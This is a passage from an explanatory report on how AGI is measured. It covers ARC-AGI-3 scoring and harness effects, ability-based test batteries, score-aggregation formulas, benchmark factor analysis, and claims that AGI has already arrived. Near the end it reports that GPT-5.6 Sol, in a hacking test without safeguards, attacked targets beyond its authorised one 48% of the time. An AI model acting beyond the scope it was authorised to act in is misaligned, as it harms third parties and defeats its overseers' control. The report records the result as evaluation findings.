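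Suppose a game has five levels, each with a baseline of ten moves, and a model finishes the first three in 10, 20 and 20 moves and then gets stuck. Its scores for those levels are 100%, 25% and 25%, and its score for the game is (1 × 100% + 2 × 25% + 3 × 25%) ÷ 15, or 15%. A model can therefore make a good deal of progress on ARC-AGI-3, completing more than half of a game's levels, and still get a low score.

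The baseline was originally the performance of the second-best person on each level. After launch, ARC Prize changed it to the median performance among people who finished the level, and raised the maximum level score from 100% to 115%. ARC Prize explained that in at least one level, a lucky early choice could save moves that skill could not recover, so one lucky player could set an unreasonable standard. It also noted that someone who easily beat the baseline on all but one level still could not score 100% overall.

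The foundation says the two changes added about half a percentage point to the scores of people and machines, and the reasons for them are sensible. But to get a full score, a model now has to match the median finisher, where before it had to match nearly the best. Some groups of finishers are also tiny. Only two people finished the public game bp35, and the foundation's rule for picking the median would make the slower of the two the baseline for the last level.

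### From under 1% to 100%

ARC Prize's launch announcement put frontier AI at 0.26%. The April revision of the technical paper, which uses the new scoring, lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the best model at release, with 0.50%. A model that finished only the introductory first level of every five-level game, at the slowest pace the foundation allows, would score about 0.27%, so the leading models were hardly getting past that level.

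A much simpler system had done better in a preview contest the previous summer. A small image network learned which actions would change the picture and scored 12.58% on three hidden games. The games were different, so the scores aren't strictly comparable, but they suggest that the language models were bad even at systematic exploration.

ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how the two models went wrong. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 noticed that one key turned the container and another dipped it in paint, but never combined them into a plan. GPT-5.5 mistook unfamiliar games for ones it had read about, and played a puzzle about combining keys as if it were Breakout. Opus finished the first level of ka59 in 37 moves with a wrong idea of what clicking did, and that success misled it into keeping the idea on the second level, where it didn't work.

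Scores rose very quickly after that. Most of the official figures come from the same two harnesses that produced Astra's two scores. The standard harness carries forward only the model's visible replies. The other, which ARC Prize calls the Provider Adapter, also condenses long conversations so they still fit in the model's memory.

| Month in 2026 | Model | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
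| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| October | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.72% |
| November | Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 99.09% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

ARC Prize's results page doesn't state the harness for each figure, so some of the table is inferred. The foundation began publishing both kinds of score with Astra in September, so the July figures almost certainly come from the standard harness. Faisal gives both scores for GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon. He also reports that Fable 5.2 leads in the standard harness with 81.2%, so its 97.72% and Gemini 4 Carbon's 99.09% must come from a more generous set-up.

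The highest reported scores rose from 30% to nearly 100% between July and September, but part of that increase came from a change of harness. In the standard harness, the best score rose from 30% to 63% and then to 81%, which is very fast progress but still short of 100%.

Many other models still score close to zero on ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, from Thinking Machines, scores 96.5% on ARC-AGI-1, 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. Skill at the puzzles in the first two versions evidently doesn't carry over to the games in the third, which is some evidence that the third version tests something new.

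### Does the harness add ability or reveal it?

In July, before Astra came out, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol's low score had puzzled the company, because the same model had solved open problems in mathematics. When OpenAI let the model keep its reasoning and condense its history, its score tripled. The model also finished all six levels of the game cd82, where no frontier model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

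On this reading, the standard harness understates what the model can already do. The human testers remembered why they had made their last move, but a model in the standard harness has to reconstruct its reasons from whatever it wrote down. The Provider Adapter gives no hints about the games, and developers can use the same features for any other long task.

The other reading is that deciding what to remember is part of the ability. ARC Prize implies this when it expects a future AGI to win with only its own notes. The foundation also has a practical reason to keep the standard harness, since every company's model then plays under the same conditions.

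Astra's scores at different settings help to decide between these readings. The setting controls how much the model reasons before each move.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

With the adapter, extra reasoning makes almost no difference to the score. Without the adapter, the score rises steeply from low effort to maximum. The most likely explanation is that Astra spends much of its effort in the standard harness repeating reasoning it has already done. The top row is the most surprising, because the adapter raises the score from 35% to 97% even though a model that does no extended reasoning has little hidden reasoning to preserve. Much of the benefit must come from keeping the rest of the conversation.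 The adapter also cost less at every setting. On games Astra solved both with and without the adapter, it used 49% fewer tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) with the adapter.

The evidence suggests that the standard harness hid some of Astra's ability. The evidence for this is much weaker for GPT-5.6 Sol, which officially scored 7.78% on the semi-private games and 13.33% on the easier public ones. Tripling the higher score would still give only 40%, so better memory can't explain the whole difference between the July model and the September one.

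Harnesses built specifically for these games can supply some or all of the solution. ARC Prize has published one that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves, to show how little a public score can mean. A less obvious example is a harness that researchers at Duke University built while looking at three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but stayed at 0% on another, which suggests that the researchers had built part of the solution into the harness.

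Zeng, Wang and colleagues had more consistent success in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. Their harness makes a model write the rules of each game as a program, check the program against everything that has happened so far, and use it to plan. With Claude Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, it scored about 99% without any change to the models' weights. The figure overstates performance, because they tested on the public games, used a second model to rerun any game that scored below 80, and kept the better result. Still, the harness imposes a general method that scientists would recognise, and the result shows that mid-2026 models could do most of the work of solving these games if something made them organise it.

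Astra does much of this without being told to. ARC Prize found that it invented a shorthand for each game, recording where objects were and which moves were needed in what order. In a separate test that let it run code, it wrote its own maze solvers and planners and checked their predictions against the game. ARC Prize treats those results as the joint performance of the model and its tools, because the human testers had neither a code interpreter nor a notepad. By the same reasoning, even the standard harness gives a model something the testers lacked, because it lets the model keep written notes.

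Much smaller systems can also do well with enough preparation. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes a contest entry that runs an open model on a single graphics card, without internet access. The agent tests ideas about a game in short bursts of moves and records in files which rules it has confirmed and which it has ruled out. It scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard. Its weights were not trained on the test games, but Frieder designed the whole system for ARC, so the score partly reflects his understanding of what the games require.

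### Fewer moves than people

ARC Prize had expected that even when AI systems could finish the games, they would need many more moves than people. With the Provider Adapter, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize acknowledges that its prediction was wrong, and now thinks that frontier models either misunderstand a game completely or understand it and then play it in about as few moves as a person.

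This is the strongest result in the series, because the number of moves is a reasonable stand-in for experience, the E in Chollet's formula. The old complaint that machines need thousands of times more practice than people doesn't apply to Astra in these games.

The comparison does favour Astra in one respect. The testers earned $5 for each game they finished and nothing for saving moves, and their session lasted only 90 minutes, so it made sense for them to learn by pressing keys to see what happened. Astra can reason at length before every move, and the score doesn't count that reasoning. People would presumably also stop and think if each move reduced their earnings. Astra needed only about half as many moves as the testers, so it might well have won anyway, but nobody has tested this.

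The score also leaves out computation. The near-perfect run cost about $19,000 for 55 games, or roughly $340 per game, whereas ARC Prize paid its testers about $13 per game attempted. Chollet's formula leaves out computation as well, so the amount used is not an objection under his definition, but it would be a serious one under Wang's and Bennett's resource-limited definitions.

The score doesn't measure the P in the formula, or whatever Astra learned in training. If OpenAI had trained it on many games of this kind, it would resemble System B in the example, with few bits left to work out for itself. The foundation tried to prevent this by making the private games unlike the public ones. Outsiders can't check how well that worked without knowing what was in the training data.

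Other evidence suggests that the improvement doesn't come only from practice on similar tasks. In the same months, several new models began to get better with practice at Earthborne Rangers, a game that developers had little reason to train on. The technical paper *ARC-AGI-3* had argued in the spring that models, unlike people, can reason only in fields they already know well. Astra's success in games designed to need no such knowledge is hard to reconcile with that claim, unless Astra's developers knew far more about the games than the foundation intended.

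### Have the goalposts moved?

ARC Prize has now replaced its test twice after models mastered it, and plans to do so again. Critics of this habit can cite a complaint AI researchers have made for decades, that whatever a machine can do stops counting as intelligence. Discussing the complaint in 2019, Chollet thought people had been mistaken about the old goals rather than unfair to the machines. A person needs general intelligence to learn chess, so people assumed that a machine would need it to play. When engineers found a narrower method, the right conclusion was that chess had been a bad test.

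That argument is convincing about chess, but less so about ARC-AGI-3. Chollet and his colleagues designed it to measure learning itself, so that no narrow method would work. They can't easily conclude that a high score on it doesn't require intelligence either, unless they can show that the models found a shortcut. They have offered evidence of shortcuts for the first two versions, but not for Astra's result on the third, which they describe as real progress.

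The foundation's better defence is that it warned at launch about what a full score would mean. It describes the series as a measure of the remaining gap between AI and people, and such a measure has to change as the gap does. It is consistent to treat a test as necessary but not sufficient, as a driving examiner does with the eyesight check.

But the foundation has also drawn a stronger conclusion from the test. It published its human results with the words "We do not yet have AGI. This dataset is the receipt." That conclusion relied on people's lead over machines in these games, which has since disappeared. The loss of that lead doesn't establish that Astra is AGI, but it removes what had been the foundation's best published evidence that such systems aren't.

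Chollet gave a clearer criterion for AGI in December 2024, after o3 did well on the first set of puzzles. He wrote that AGI will have arrived when it is no longer possible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that standard the foundation is right to withhold the label, because ordinary people can play a simple game that doesn't wait for them, while models as recent as GPT-6.1 Sol do very badly at this. The foundation's own games don't test this ability, because they wait for the player to move.

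The next test may depart from that standard. Faisal reports that the foundation hopes to release ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027 and is aiming it at an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas rather than applying known ones. Most people seldom have an idea that is new to the world. If untrained people can't do the new tasks either, a model's failure on them will be weak evidence that it lacks something people have, and the charge of moving the goalposts will be much harder to answer.

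## Test batteries modelled on human mental abilities

A system could master ARC Prize's games and still be unable to follow a film or remember yesterday's conversation. Because no single puzzle covers everything the human mind does, psychologists give people many short tests of different abilities. Several groups of AI researchers have borrowed this method. They list human mental abilities, test a machine on each, and judge its generality from the profile of results.

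### Ten abilities worth ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as a machine that at least equals a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. The paper takes its list of abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory. Psychologists built this theory from a century of test results, and it underlies nearly all the major clinical intelligence tests. The theory has three layers. The bottom layer contains more than 80 narrow abilities, such as recalling a list in any order. These are grouped into fewer broad abilities, such as visual processing, and the top layer is a single general factor.

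The psychologist Kevin McGrew, who co-wrote the definition, had earlier listed 16 broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), the definition leaves out six physical or sensory ones. Hendrycks and colleagues say they wanted to measure the mind, not the quality of its sensors or limbs. They arranged the rest into ten abilities, each worth a tenth of the total score.

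| Ability | Example of a task | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8% | 9% |
| Reading and writing | Find the typing errors in a passage | 6% | 10% |
| Mathematics | Solve a calculus problem | 4% | 10% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Work out the rule behind a pattern | 0% | 7% |
| Working memory | Put a list of nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2% | 4% |
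| Long-term memory storage | Recall the subject of yesterday's conversation | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | List uses for a pencil; answer without inventing facts | 4% | 4% |
| Visual processing | Find the way through a maze | 0% | 4% |
| Auditory processing | Say whether two rhythms are the same | 0% | 6% |
| Speed | Copy out a passage quickly | 3% | 3% |
| Total | | 27% | 57% |

The definition is a list of tasks, with no fixed set of questions. Anyone can check by hand whether a model can do each task, using the best tests available at the time. The lack of fixed questions makes it hard for a developer to raise a model's score by training on the test, but two careful graders could reach different totals. Hendrycks and colleagues accept this and leave readers to decide whether a grader's judgement is reasonable.

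The equal top-level weights also hide some odd choices at the level below. Common sense is worth 2 points out of 100, the same as calculus, while the quality of a system's synthetic voice is worth 3. Common sense presumably helps with many of the other tasks too. Hendrycks and colleagues say that they chose equal weights to favour breadth and that other weights could be reasonable.

A full score represents someone who has mastered everything on the list, so GPT-5's 57% does not mean that it has 57% of an ordinary person's abilities. The sample questions cover the role of Iran's Guardian Council and the use of contrapposto in ancient sculpture, and many well-educated adults would lose marks on those.

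### Where GPT-5 lost its marks

GPT-5's worst result was a score of zero on long-term memory storage. Its weights stay fixed after training, so it begins each new session with what Hendrycks and colleagues call "amnesia". Developers work around this by including very long texts in a model's input or letting it search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions", because a strength in one area hides a weakness in another. They doubt that long inputs can replace memory over weeks of work.

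It is less clear whether a model's own notes should count as memory. A model that saved a shopping list to a file could pass the definition's test of recalling one, and Brockman thinks it makes no difference where a memory is kept. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) points out that the definition lets the tester choose the conditions for testing memory. For example, several late-2026 models improved over ten games of Earthborne Rangers. A tester who accepted notes would probably give these models some marks for storage, while one who required lasting changes to the weights might give them none.

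GPT-5 also lost some points because it processed images poorly. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) discusses Raven's Progressive Matrices, an IQ test in which people complete a pattern of shapes. The leading models did worse than most people when given the problems as pictures. When given the same problems as written descriptions, they scored 15 to 40 points higher and beat most people. A low reasoning score can therefore reflect poor vision, so the ten scores in a profile are less independent than they appear.

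Adam Khoja, who also worked on the definition, thought ordinary engineering could fix nearly all of GPT-5's weaknesses, but expected memory storage to need a breakthrough about as large as the first reasoning models. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a publicly released model would score at least 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. A system with no memory storage can't score more than 90%, so a model would need at least half of the points for memory storage to reach 95%.

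The website of Hendrycks and colleagues lists only GPT-4 and GPT-5, and there appear to be no published totals for GPT-6 Astra or other 2026 models. The 57% is almost certainly out of date as a description of the best systems. GPT-5 got half the available marks for induction, for instance, and models have since scored over 95% on both sets of ARC grid puzzles, which test much the same ability.

### Google DeepMind's levels and faculties

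*Levels of AGI* (Morris and colleagues, 2023) rated ChatGPT as general but only "Emerging" on a grid that measures systems against percentiles of human performance. According to *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), a "Competent" AGI must reach the 50th percentile of skilled adults on most tasks, an "Expert" the 90th and a "Virtuoso" the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system must outperform everyone. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo is a Virtuoso on this scale, but as a narrow system rather than a general one.

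*Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) reproduces the ratings, which class ChatGPT, Bard, Llama 2 and the first Gemini as "Emerging". There appears to be no official rating of the 2026 models. Astra would surely do better on many tasks, but without an agreed list of tasks, nobody can say whether it is "Competent".

The grid also has only two levels of breadth, narrow and general. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports that Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel objected to this and proposed five levels of generality, based on how many kinds of task an agent has mastered. Their scale can show a system becoming gradually more general, as most real systems do.

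*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) sets out Google DeepMind's newer framework, which starts from human psychology. Shane Legg, who worked on it, had helped to define intelligence without reference to people nearly twenty years earlier. The framework lists eight basic faculties: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing what one knows) and executive functions such as planning. Two more, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of the others.

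Burnell and colleagues criticize earlier efforts, including the ten-ability definition, for lacking robust comparisons with people. Under their plan, a large and representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education would do the same tasks as the machine, with the same instructions and tools. Outsiders would check the tasks, and the questions would stay private so that models couldn't be trained on them. The result for each faculty would be the percentage of people the machine outperforms.

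They propose to test whole systems, including any built-in tools, because developers often don't reveal how the parts fit together. They admit that this creates difficulties. For example, if a system can search the internet during a test of historical knowledge, the test measures its ability to search rather than its memory.

A system that beat the human median on all ten faculties would, in their view, probably do well in many real situations. Most adults would fail this test, even though it is supposed to represent them. Half of all people are below the median on any one faculty, so if the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be above the median on all of them. The true proportion is higher because human abilities tend to go together.

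The framework has not produced an assessment of current AI. Burnell and colleagues illustrate it with invented systems because they think existing tests are inadequate, with large gaps in learning, metacognition, attention and social cognition. In March 2026, *Measuring progress toward AGI* (Burnell and Kelly, 2026) announced a public contest to build better tests. No scores for real systems appear to have followed.

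### Nine perfect scores and a zero

Even with perfect tests, someone would have to decide how to combine the ten scores. If a system scores 100 on nine abilities and 0 on the tenth, its arithmetic mean is 90. Its geometric mean is 0, because one zero makes the product of the scores zero, and its minimum is also 0.

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, treats these rules as members of one family:

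$$M_p = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i^{\,p}\right)^{1/p}$$

Here s is the score on each ability, n is the number of abilities, and p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. When p is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. As p approaches 0 it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which is harsher still. As p falls without limit, the result approaches the lowest score. The rules disagree most when one ability is nearly missing:

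| Score on the tenth ability (others 100) | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 90.1 | 63 | 9 | 1 |
| 10 | 91 | 79 | 53 | 10 |
| 50 | 95 | 93 | 91 | 50 |

If a system scores 100 on nine of ten abilities, improving from 0 to 1 on the tenth raises the arithmetic mean only from 90 to 90.1 but raises the geometric mean from 0 to 63. Few tests could reliably distinguish a score of 0 from a score of 1, so the geometric mean can depend mainly on measurement error.

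Fourati argues for the stricter rules because mental abilities depend on one another. Someone who reasoned brilliantly but forgot everything overnight would struggle in most jobs, and getting better at mathematics would not help. Hendrycks and colleagues similarly warn that a system that scored 90% overall but had no memory storage would be severely limited, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability alongside the total.

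Scoring general intelligence by the minimum or geometric mean of the ability scores gives absurd results for some people. A blind person would score 0 on visual processing and therefore 0 overall, but nobody would conclude that this person lacks general intelligence. Fourati argues that an AI that fails completely at memory or perception can't be general, but this seems much more plausible for memory than for sight. Burnell and colleagues allow that a system may not need every sense to behave intelligently. A good rule would have to treat some abilities as essential and others as replaceable, which none of the simple formulas does.

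Fourati applied the formulas to the profiles of GPT-4 and GPT-5, using a slightly earlier total of 58% for GPT-5. GPT-5's geometric mean was 16 and its harmonic mean was 0, while both means were 0 for GPT-4. Fourati prefers to average the results over p from −1 to 1, which gives 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5.

These figures depend on how Fourati handled zeros. GPT-5 scored 0 for memory storage, which should make its geometric mean 0, but Fourati replaced every zero with a very small positive number and got 16. A number a thousand times smaller would have given 8. The geometric mean in the AI GameStore study had the same weakness. Fourati also notes that GPT-5's results on ARC-AGI-2, which were between 10% and 18%, are closer to 24% than to 58%. This is weak support, because a percentage on one scale may not mean the same as a percentage on the other.

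*The Geometry of Benchmarks* (2025) proposes one of the strictest rules. It takes a system's worst result within each family of abilities, then requires every family to pass a threshold. The frameworks would judge the system with nine perfect scores as follows:

| Framework | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Arithmetic mean, with AGI at 100% | 90% of the way to AGI |
| Morris and colleagues | A set level on most tasks | Could pass, if nine abilities out of ten cover "most" tasks |
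| Burnell and colleagues | No total; each faculty against the human median | Doesn't match human generality |
| Fourati | Average over a range of rules | Well below 90%, by an amount that depends on the number used for zero |
| *The Geometry of Benchmarks* | Worst result in each family, with a threshold for every family | Fails every level that requires the tenth ability |

The choice of rule matters less at the very top, because Hendrycks and colleagues give a system 100% only if it has full marks on every ability, and the mean and the minimum are then equal. Below 100%, the two rules give different distances from the top, and every current system is in that range.

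### Do machine scores share a common factor?

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one kind of mental test usually do well on others. He proposed a single factor behind all the scores, which he called *g* for general intelligence. Because human scores tend to rise and fall together, adding up someone's scores loses little information.

Factor analysis is a set of methods for finding such factors. It starts with the correlations between every pair of tests and looks for a few underlying quantities that could account for them. Principal component analysis, a close relative, finds the single weighted total that captures as much as possible of the variation between test-takers. If K tests all have the same correlation r with one another, that total captures this share of the variation:

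$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

The first component's share of the variance ranges from 20% when five tests are unrelated (r = 0), the same as any one test would capture alone, to 100% when they are perfectly correlated. In batteries of tests given to people, it is typically 40–60%.

In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) ran this analysis on language models. The data covered 39 models and 14 benchmarks, but more than half the scores were missing. Only 19 models had results on all five main benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. The first component accounted for 90% of the variation in those results, and all five benchmarks contributed to it almost equally.

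Krakauer also describes an earlier study by David Ilić and Gilles Gignac (2024), who analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 benchmarks and found a common factor that accounted for about 66% of the variation. They hesitated to call it intelligence because they thought it looked more like acquired knowledge than the ability to reason about new problems, and suggested the name "artificial general achievement".

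These shares are larger than the human ones. Krakauer concludes, "In strictly psychometric terms, AI models exhibit general intelligence." Here "general intelligence" means that models that score high on one test tend to score high on others, which does not show how many things a model can do.

Epoch AI's Capabilities Index relies on the same pattern when it combines many benchmarks into one scale. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, and Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, scores 162. The organisation's newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. These scores show that models have become more capable overall on the index's benchmarks, but not which abilities improved. An ability that none of the benchmarks tests doesn't affect the scores.

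### A factor across models and a factor across people

If children aged 5 to 15 took tests of vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed, their scores would correlate strongly because older children do better at all three. This would not show that running and vocabulary depend on the same ability. Comparisons between language models have the same problem, since developers build each new model to beat the previous ones.

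Krakauer tried to remove this effect by estimating how much each benchmark score rises with a model's release date and analysing only the differences from that trend. The trend explained 47% to 72% of the variation in scores, depending on the benchmark. After this adjustment, the average correlation between benchmarks was 0.71 and the first component captured 77% of the remaining variation, as the formula predicts: (1 + 4 × 0.71) ÷ 5 = 0.77. Among models released around the same time, those that score well on one benchmark therefore still tend to score well on the others.

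But the common factor in the models' scores could have several causes. The models learn from overlapping collections of text, and developers know which benchmarks people will use to compare their models. More computing power also lets a developer train a larger model, which improves most scores at once. Psychologists disagree about the cause of the factor in human scores, *g*, too. Some think it is a real mental capacity, while others think it appears because different tests draw on overlapping sets of skills. The models' factor is even harder to interpret, because the test-takers are products of a few competing companies, not a sample from a natural population.

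A common factor can also miss a weakness that all the test-takers share, because factor analysis describes how they differ from one another. GPT-4 and GPT-5 both scored 0 for long-term memory storage. If every model did, scores on that test wouldn't vary, so they couldn't correlate with scores on any other test. The common factor would look just as strong, even though every model lacked an ability that people have. Factor analysis therefore can't show how general any of the models is.

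Krakauer suspects that the common factor is weakening as developers build models that specialise in reasoning. On a set of four benchmarks, the first component captured 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, 80% for the next six months, and 64% after that. The last figure comes from only four models, which Krakauer acknowledges is too few to confirm the change. When Krakauer added models one at a time and analysed the whole group, the share stayed above 90%.

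Krakauer's other evidence for specialisation is that most of the correlations between benchmarks were negative after the common factor was removed, with an average of −0.24. Most of this pattern comes from arithmetic rather than from a trade-off in which models that are unusually good at one thing are worse at another. The five benchmarks had almost equal weight in the common factor, so removing it made each model's remaining scores add up to about zero. With five benchmarks, that alone makes the average correlation about −0.25, whatever the models' abilities.

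Scores on competition mathematics and graduate science still had a correlation of 0.59, while those on graduate science and school arithmetic had a correlation of −0.80. This suggests that hard reasoning is partly separate from routine calculation, though the evidence from 19 models is thin.

### Generality without intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers should stop trying to measure intelligence in machines. They say that people who test for it usually make three assumptions: that a system should do many different tasks, that some fixed set of tasks can represent intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property behind success on those tasks. They keep only the first, which they call generality.

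Dhar and colleagues illustrate this with three engineers who each build a robot for handball, badminton and polo. The first trains the robot on all three sports. The second assumes that handball and badminton are representative, and ends up with a robot that can't play polo. The third looks for a hidden "athletic intelligence" that would explain success in every sport. Dhar and colleagues say this engineer can't find one because the sports make conflicting demands. The example shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden ability, but it doesn't rule out such an ability, because the conflict between the sports is an assumption of the story.

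Their evidence about real models is that higher scorers on ARC's puzzles do not reliably do better on LMArena, a website where people vote for the answer they prefer, or on practical tasks such as extracting names from text. This is a good reason not to treat a puzzle score as a measure of every ability. But people may prefer an answer for its tone or length, so a weak link between ARC scores and votes is not much evidence about whether ARC measures reasoning. Krakauer's strong correlations also show that scores on some very different benchmarks predict one another.

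Dhar and colleagues define generality as average performance over a range of tasks, weighted by how likely each task is. They argue that testing on more tasks gives a better guarantee of performance on new ones. The error bound shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of tasks, so testing on a hundred tasks would make it about ten times tighter than testing on one. As with an opinion poll, this works only if the new tasks come from the same population as the old ones, so someone still has to choose the population.

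An average can also hide important differences. One system might fail only the hardest tasks, while another with the same average fails unpredictably, including on trivial ones. Dhar and colleagues therefore borrow a second measure from Hernández-Orallo, which orders tasks by difficulty and looks at how a system's success falls as they get harder:

$$\Gamma = \frac{1}{S}, \qquad S^2 = \int_0^\infty (h-\bar h)^2\,\psi(h)\,dh$$

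Here h is difficulty, ψ(h) is the system's success rate at that difficulty, and h̄ is the average difficulty of the tasks it succeeds on. S measures how widely its successes are spread across difficulties, and Γ is its generality. A system that succeeds on every task up to a certain difficulty and fails all harder ones has a smaller spread than a system with the same number of successes scattered over a wider range of difficulties.

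The measure is misleading on its own. Suppose System A can do every task up to difficulty 2 and nothing harder, and System B can do every task up to difficulty 10. A's spread is about 0.82 and B's is about 9.1, so A comes out as eleven times as general as B, even though B can do everything A can and more. It is useful for comparing systems of similar ability, but to compare A with B, a tester also needs to measure how difficult a task each can do.

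### Rating the tasks as well as the systems

Hernández-Orallo had earlier hoped to put people, animals and machines on one scale. He has since helped to develop a method that rates different kinds of difficulty separately. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2025) rate each question on 18 scales by how much it requires particular abilities and kinds of knowledge. A question about why tides occur might need a lot of scientific knowledge and a little reasoning, while a logic puzzle might need the reverse. A language model assigns the ratings by following written instructions.

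A system's level on each scale is roughly the demand at which it succeeds half the time. Adding a hundred easy questions to a mathematics test would raise every model's percentage score but leave this level unchanged.

To test their profiles, the researchers also used the demand ratings to predict whether each of 15 language models would answer a given question correctly, across 63 kinds of task. These predictions were better than those from methods that used the text of the questions directly, especially for tasks and benchmarks that were new to the predictor. A total such as 57% doesn't support such predictions, because it doesn't record which abilities the system has or what a new task requires.

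The 18 scales could predict a model's performance well even if they don't correspond to separate abilities inside it. The choice of scales also reflects how people classify mental work. Two tasks could have identical ratings, and a model could still succeed at one and fail at the other, if one task required something that none of the scales covers, such as keeping up with a game that doesn't pause.

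## What current systems do and fail to do in ordinary use

People usually judge a new colleague's intelligence by what the colleague says and does, without testing their memory or reasoning. Some researchers think machines should be judged the same way, and that on this everyday evidence they are already generally intelligent.

### The case from everyday evidence

In *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* (2023), Agüera y Arcas and Norvig compared the chatbots of the time with ENIAC, the first general-purpose electronic computer. ENIAC was slow and unreliable by later standards, but people could program it for kinds of work that its predecessors couldn't do. They thought ChatGPT and its rivals had made a similar advance. These systems could discuss almost any topic, perform many kinds of task and converse in dozens of languages, and some handled images and sound as well as text.

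The most important item on Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's list was the ability to learn from instructions. A user could invent the word "equiantonyms" for pairs of opposites with the same number of letters, and ask a model for examples, such as "give" and "take". Nobody had trained a model for that task. They concluded that the leading models were competent at "pretty much any information task that can be done by humans", provided someone could describe the task in words and measure the result.

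Agüera y Arcas and Norvig divide the objections into two kinds. Empirical critics predict that a method won't work, so a system that passes a well-made test proves them wrong. Prescriptive critics hold that passing isn't enough unless the machine also works in a particular way, for example by manipulating explicit symbols. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig reject prescriptive objections because they think passing a good test should be enough, and a bad test should be improved. They leave consciousness out of the definition for a similar reason, since no discovery about it would change how well a system performs.

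Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued for the same conclusion in Nature in February 2026. According to Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, they look for breadth (ability in several fields, such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance in each). They don't require perfection, mastery of every task, a human-like mechanism or superhuman ability. They point out that no individual person is perfect or has mastered everything, yet people still count as intelligent.

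Chen, Belkin and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The first is ordinary conversation, for which they could cite a 2025 experiment in which judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time. The second is expert work, such as gold-medal results in olympiads and doctoral-level problems in several fields. They think current models have reached the first two tiers. The third is revolutionary discoveries, which very few people ever make.

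Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* quotes several of their answers to objections, and philosophers replied to them underneath.

| Objection | Answer from Chen, Belkin and colleagues | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Language models have no body | People would call an alien intelligent if they knew it only by radio | Daniel Story: they define general intelligence as doing almost all human cognitive tasks, and some of those involve movement |
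| They have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi answered only when asked | Will Conner: forming new goals in new situations may be part of being general |
| They make things up | People have false memories and assert them confidently | Elisa Freschi: the models make different kinds of mistake from people |
| They need far too much data | A chess master who took ten years is as good as one who took one | Freschi: so large a difference suggests that infants learn in another way |

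The answer about goals looks less secure than it did in February. In a test with difficult or impossible hacking tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, attacked something beyond its authorised target 48% of the time. GPT-6 Astra did so in none of the cases. A model that attacks unauthorised targets is choosing intermediate goals nobody gave it, although it is still trying to complete a task that somebody set.

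A commenter on the same page strengthened the reply about mistakes by observing that a philosophy professor can usually say which of their answers are shaky. *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. The ratings often agreed, but when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgement while the models gave confident answers. This difference matters in ordinary use because someone who relies on a colleague needs to know when to check the work, though models released since that experiment may have improved.

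### Does it matter how the machine does it?

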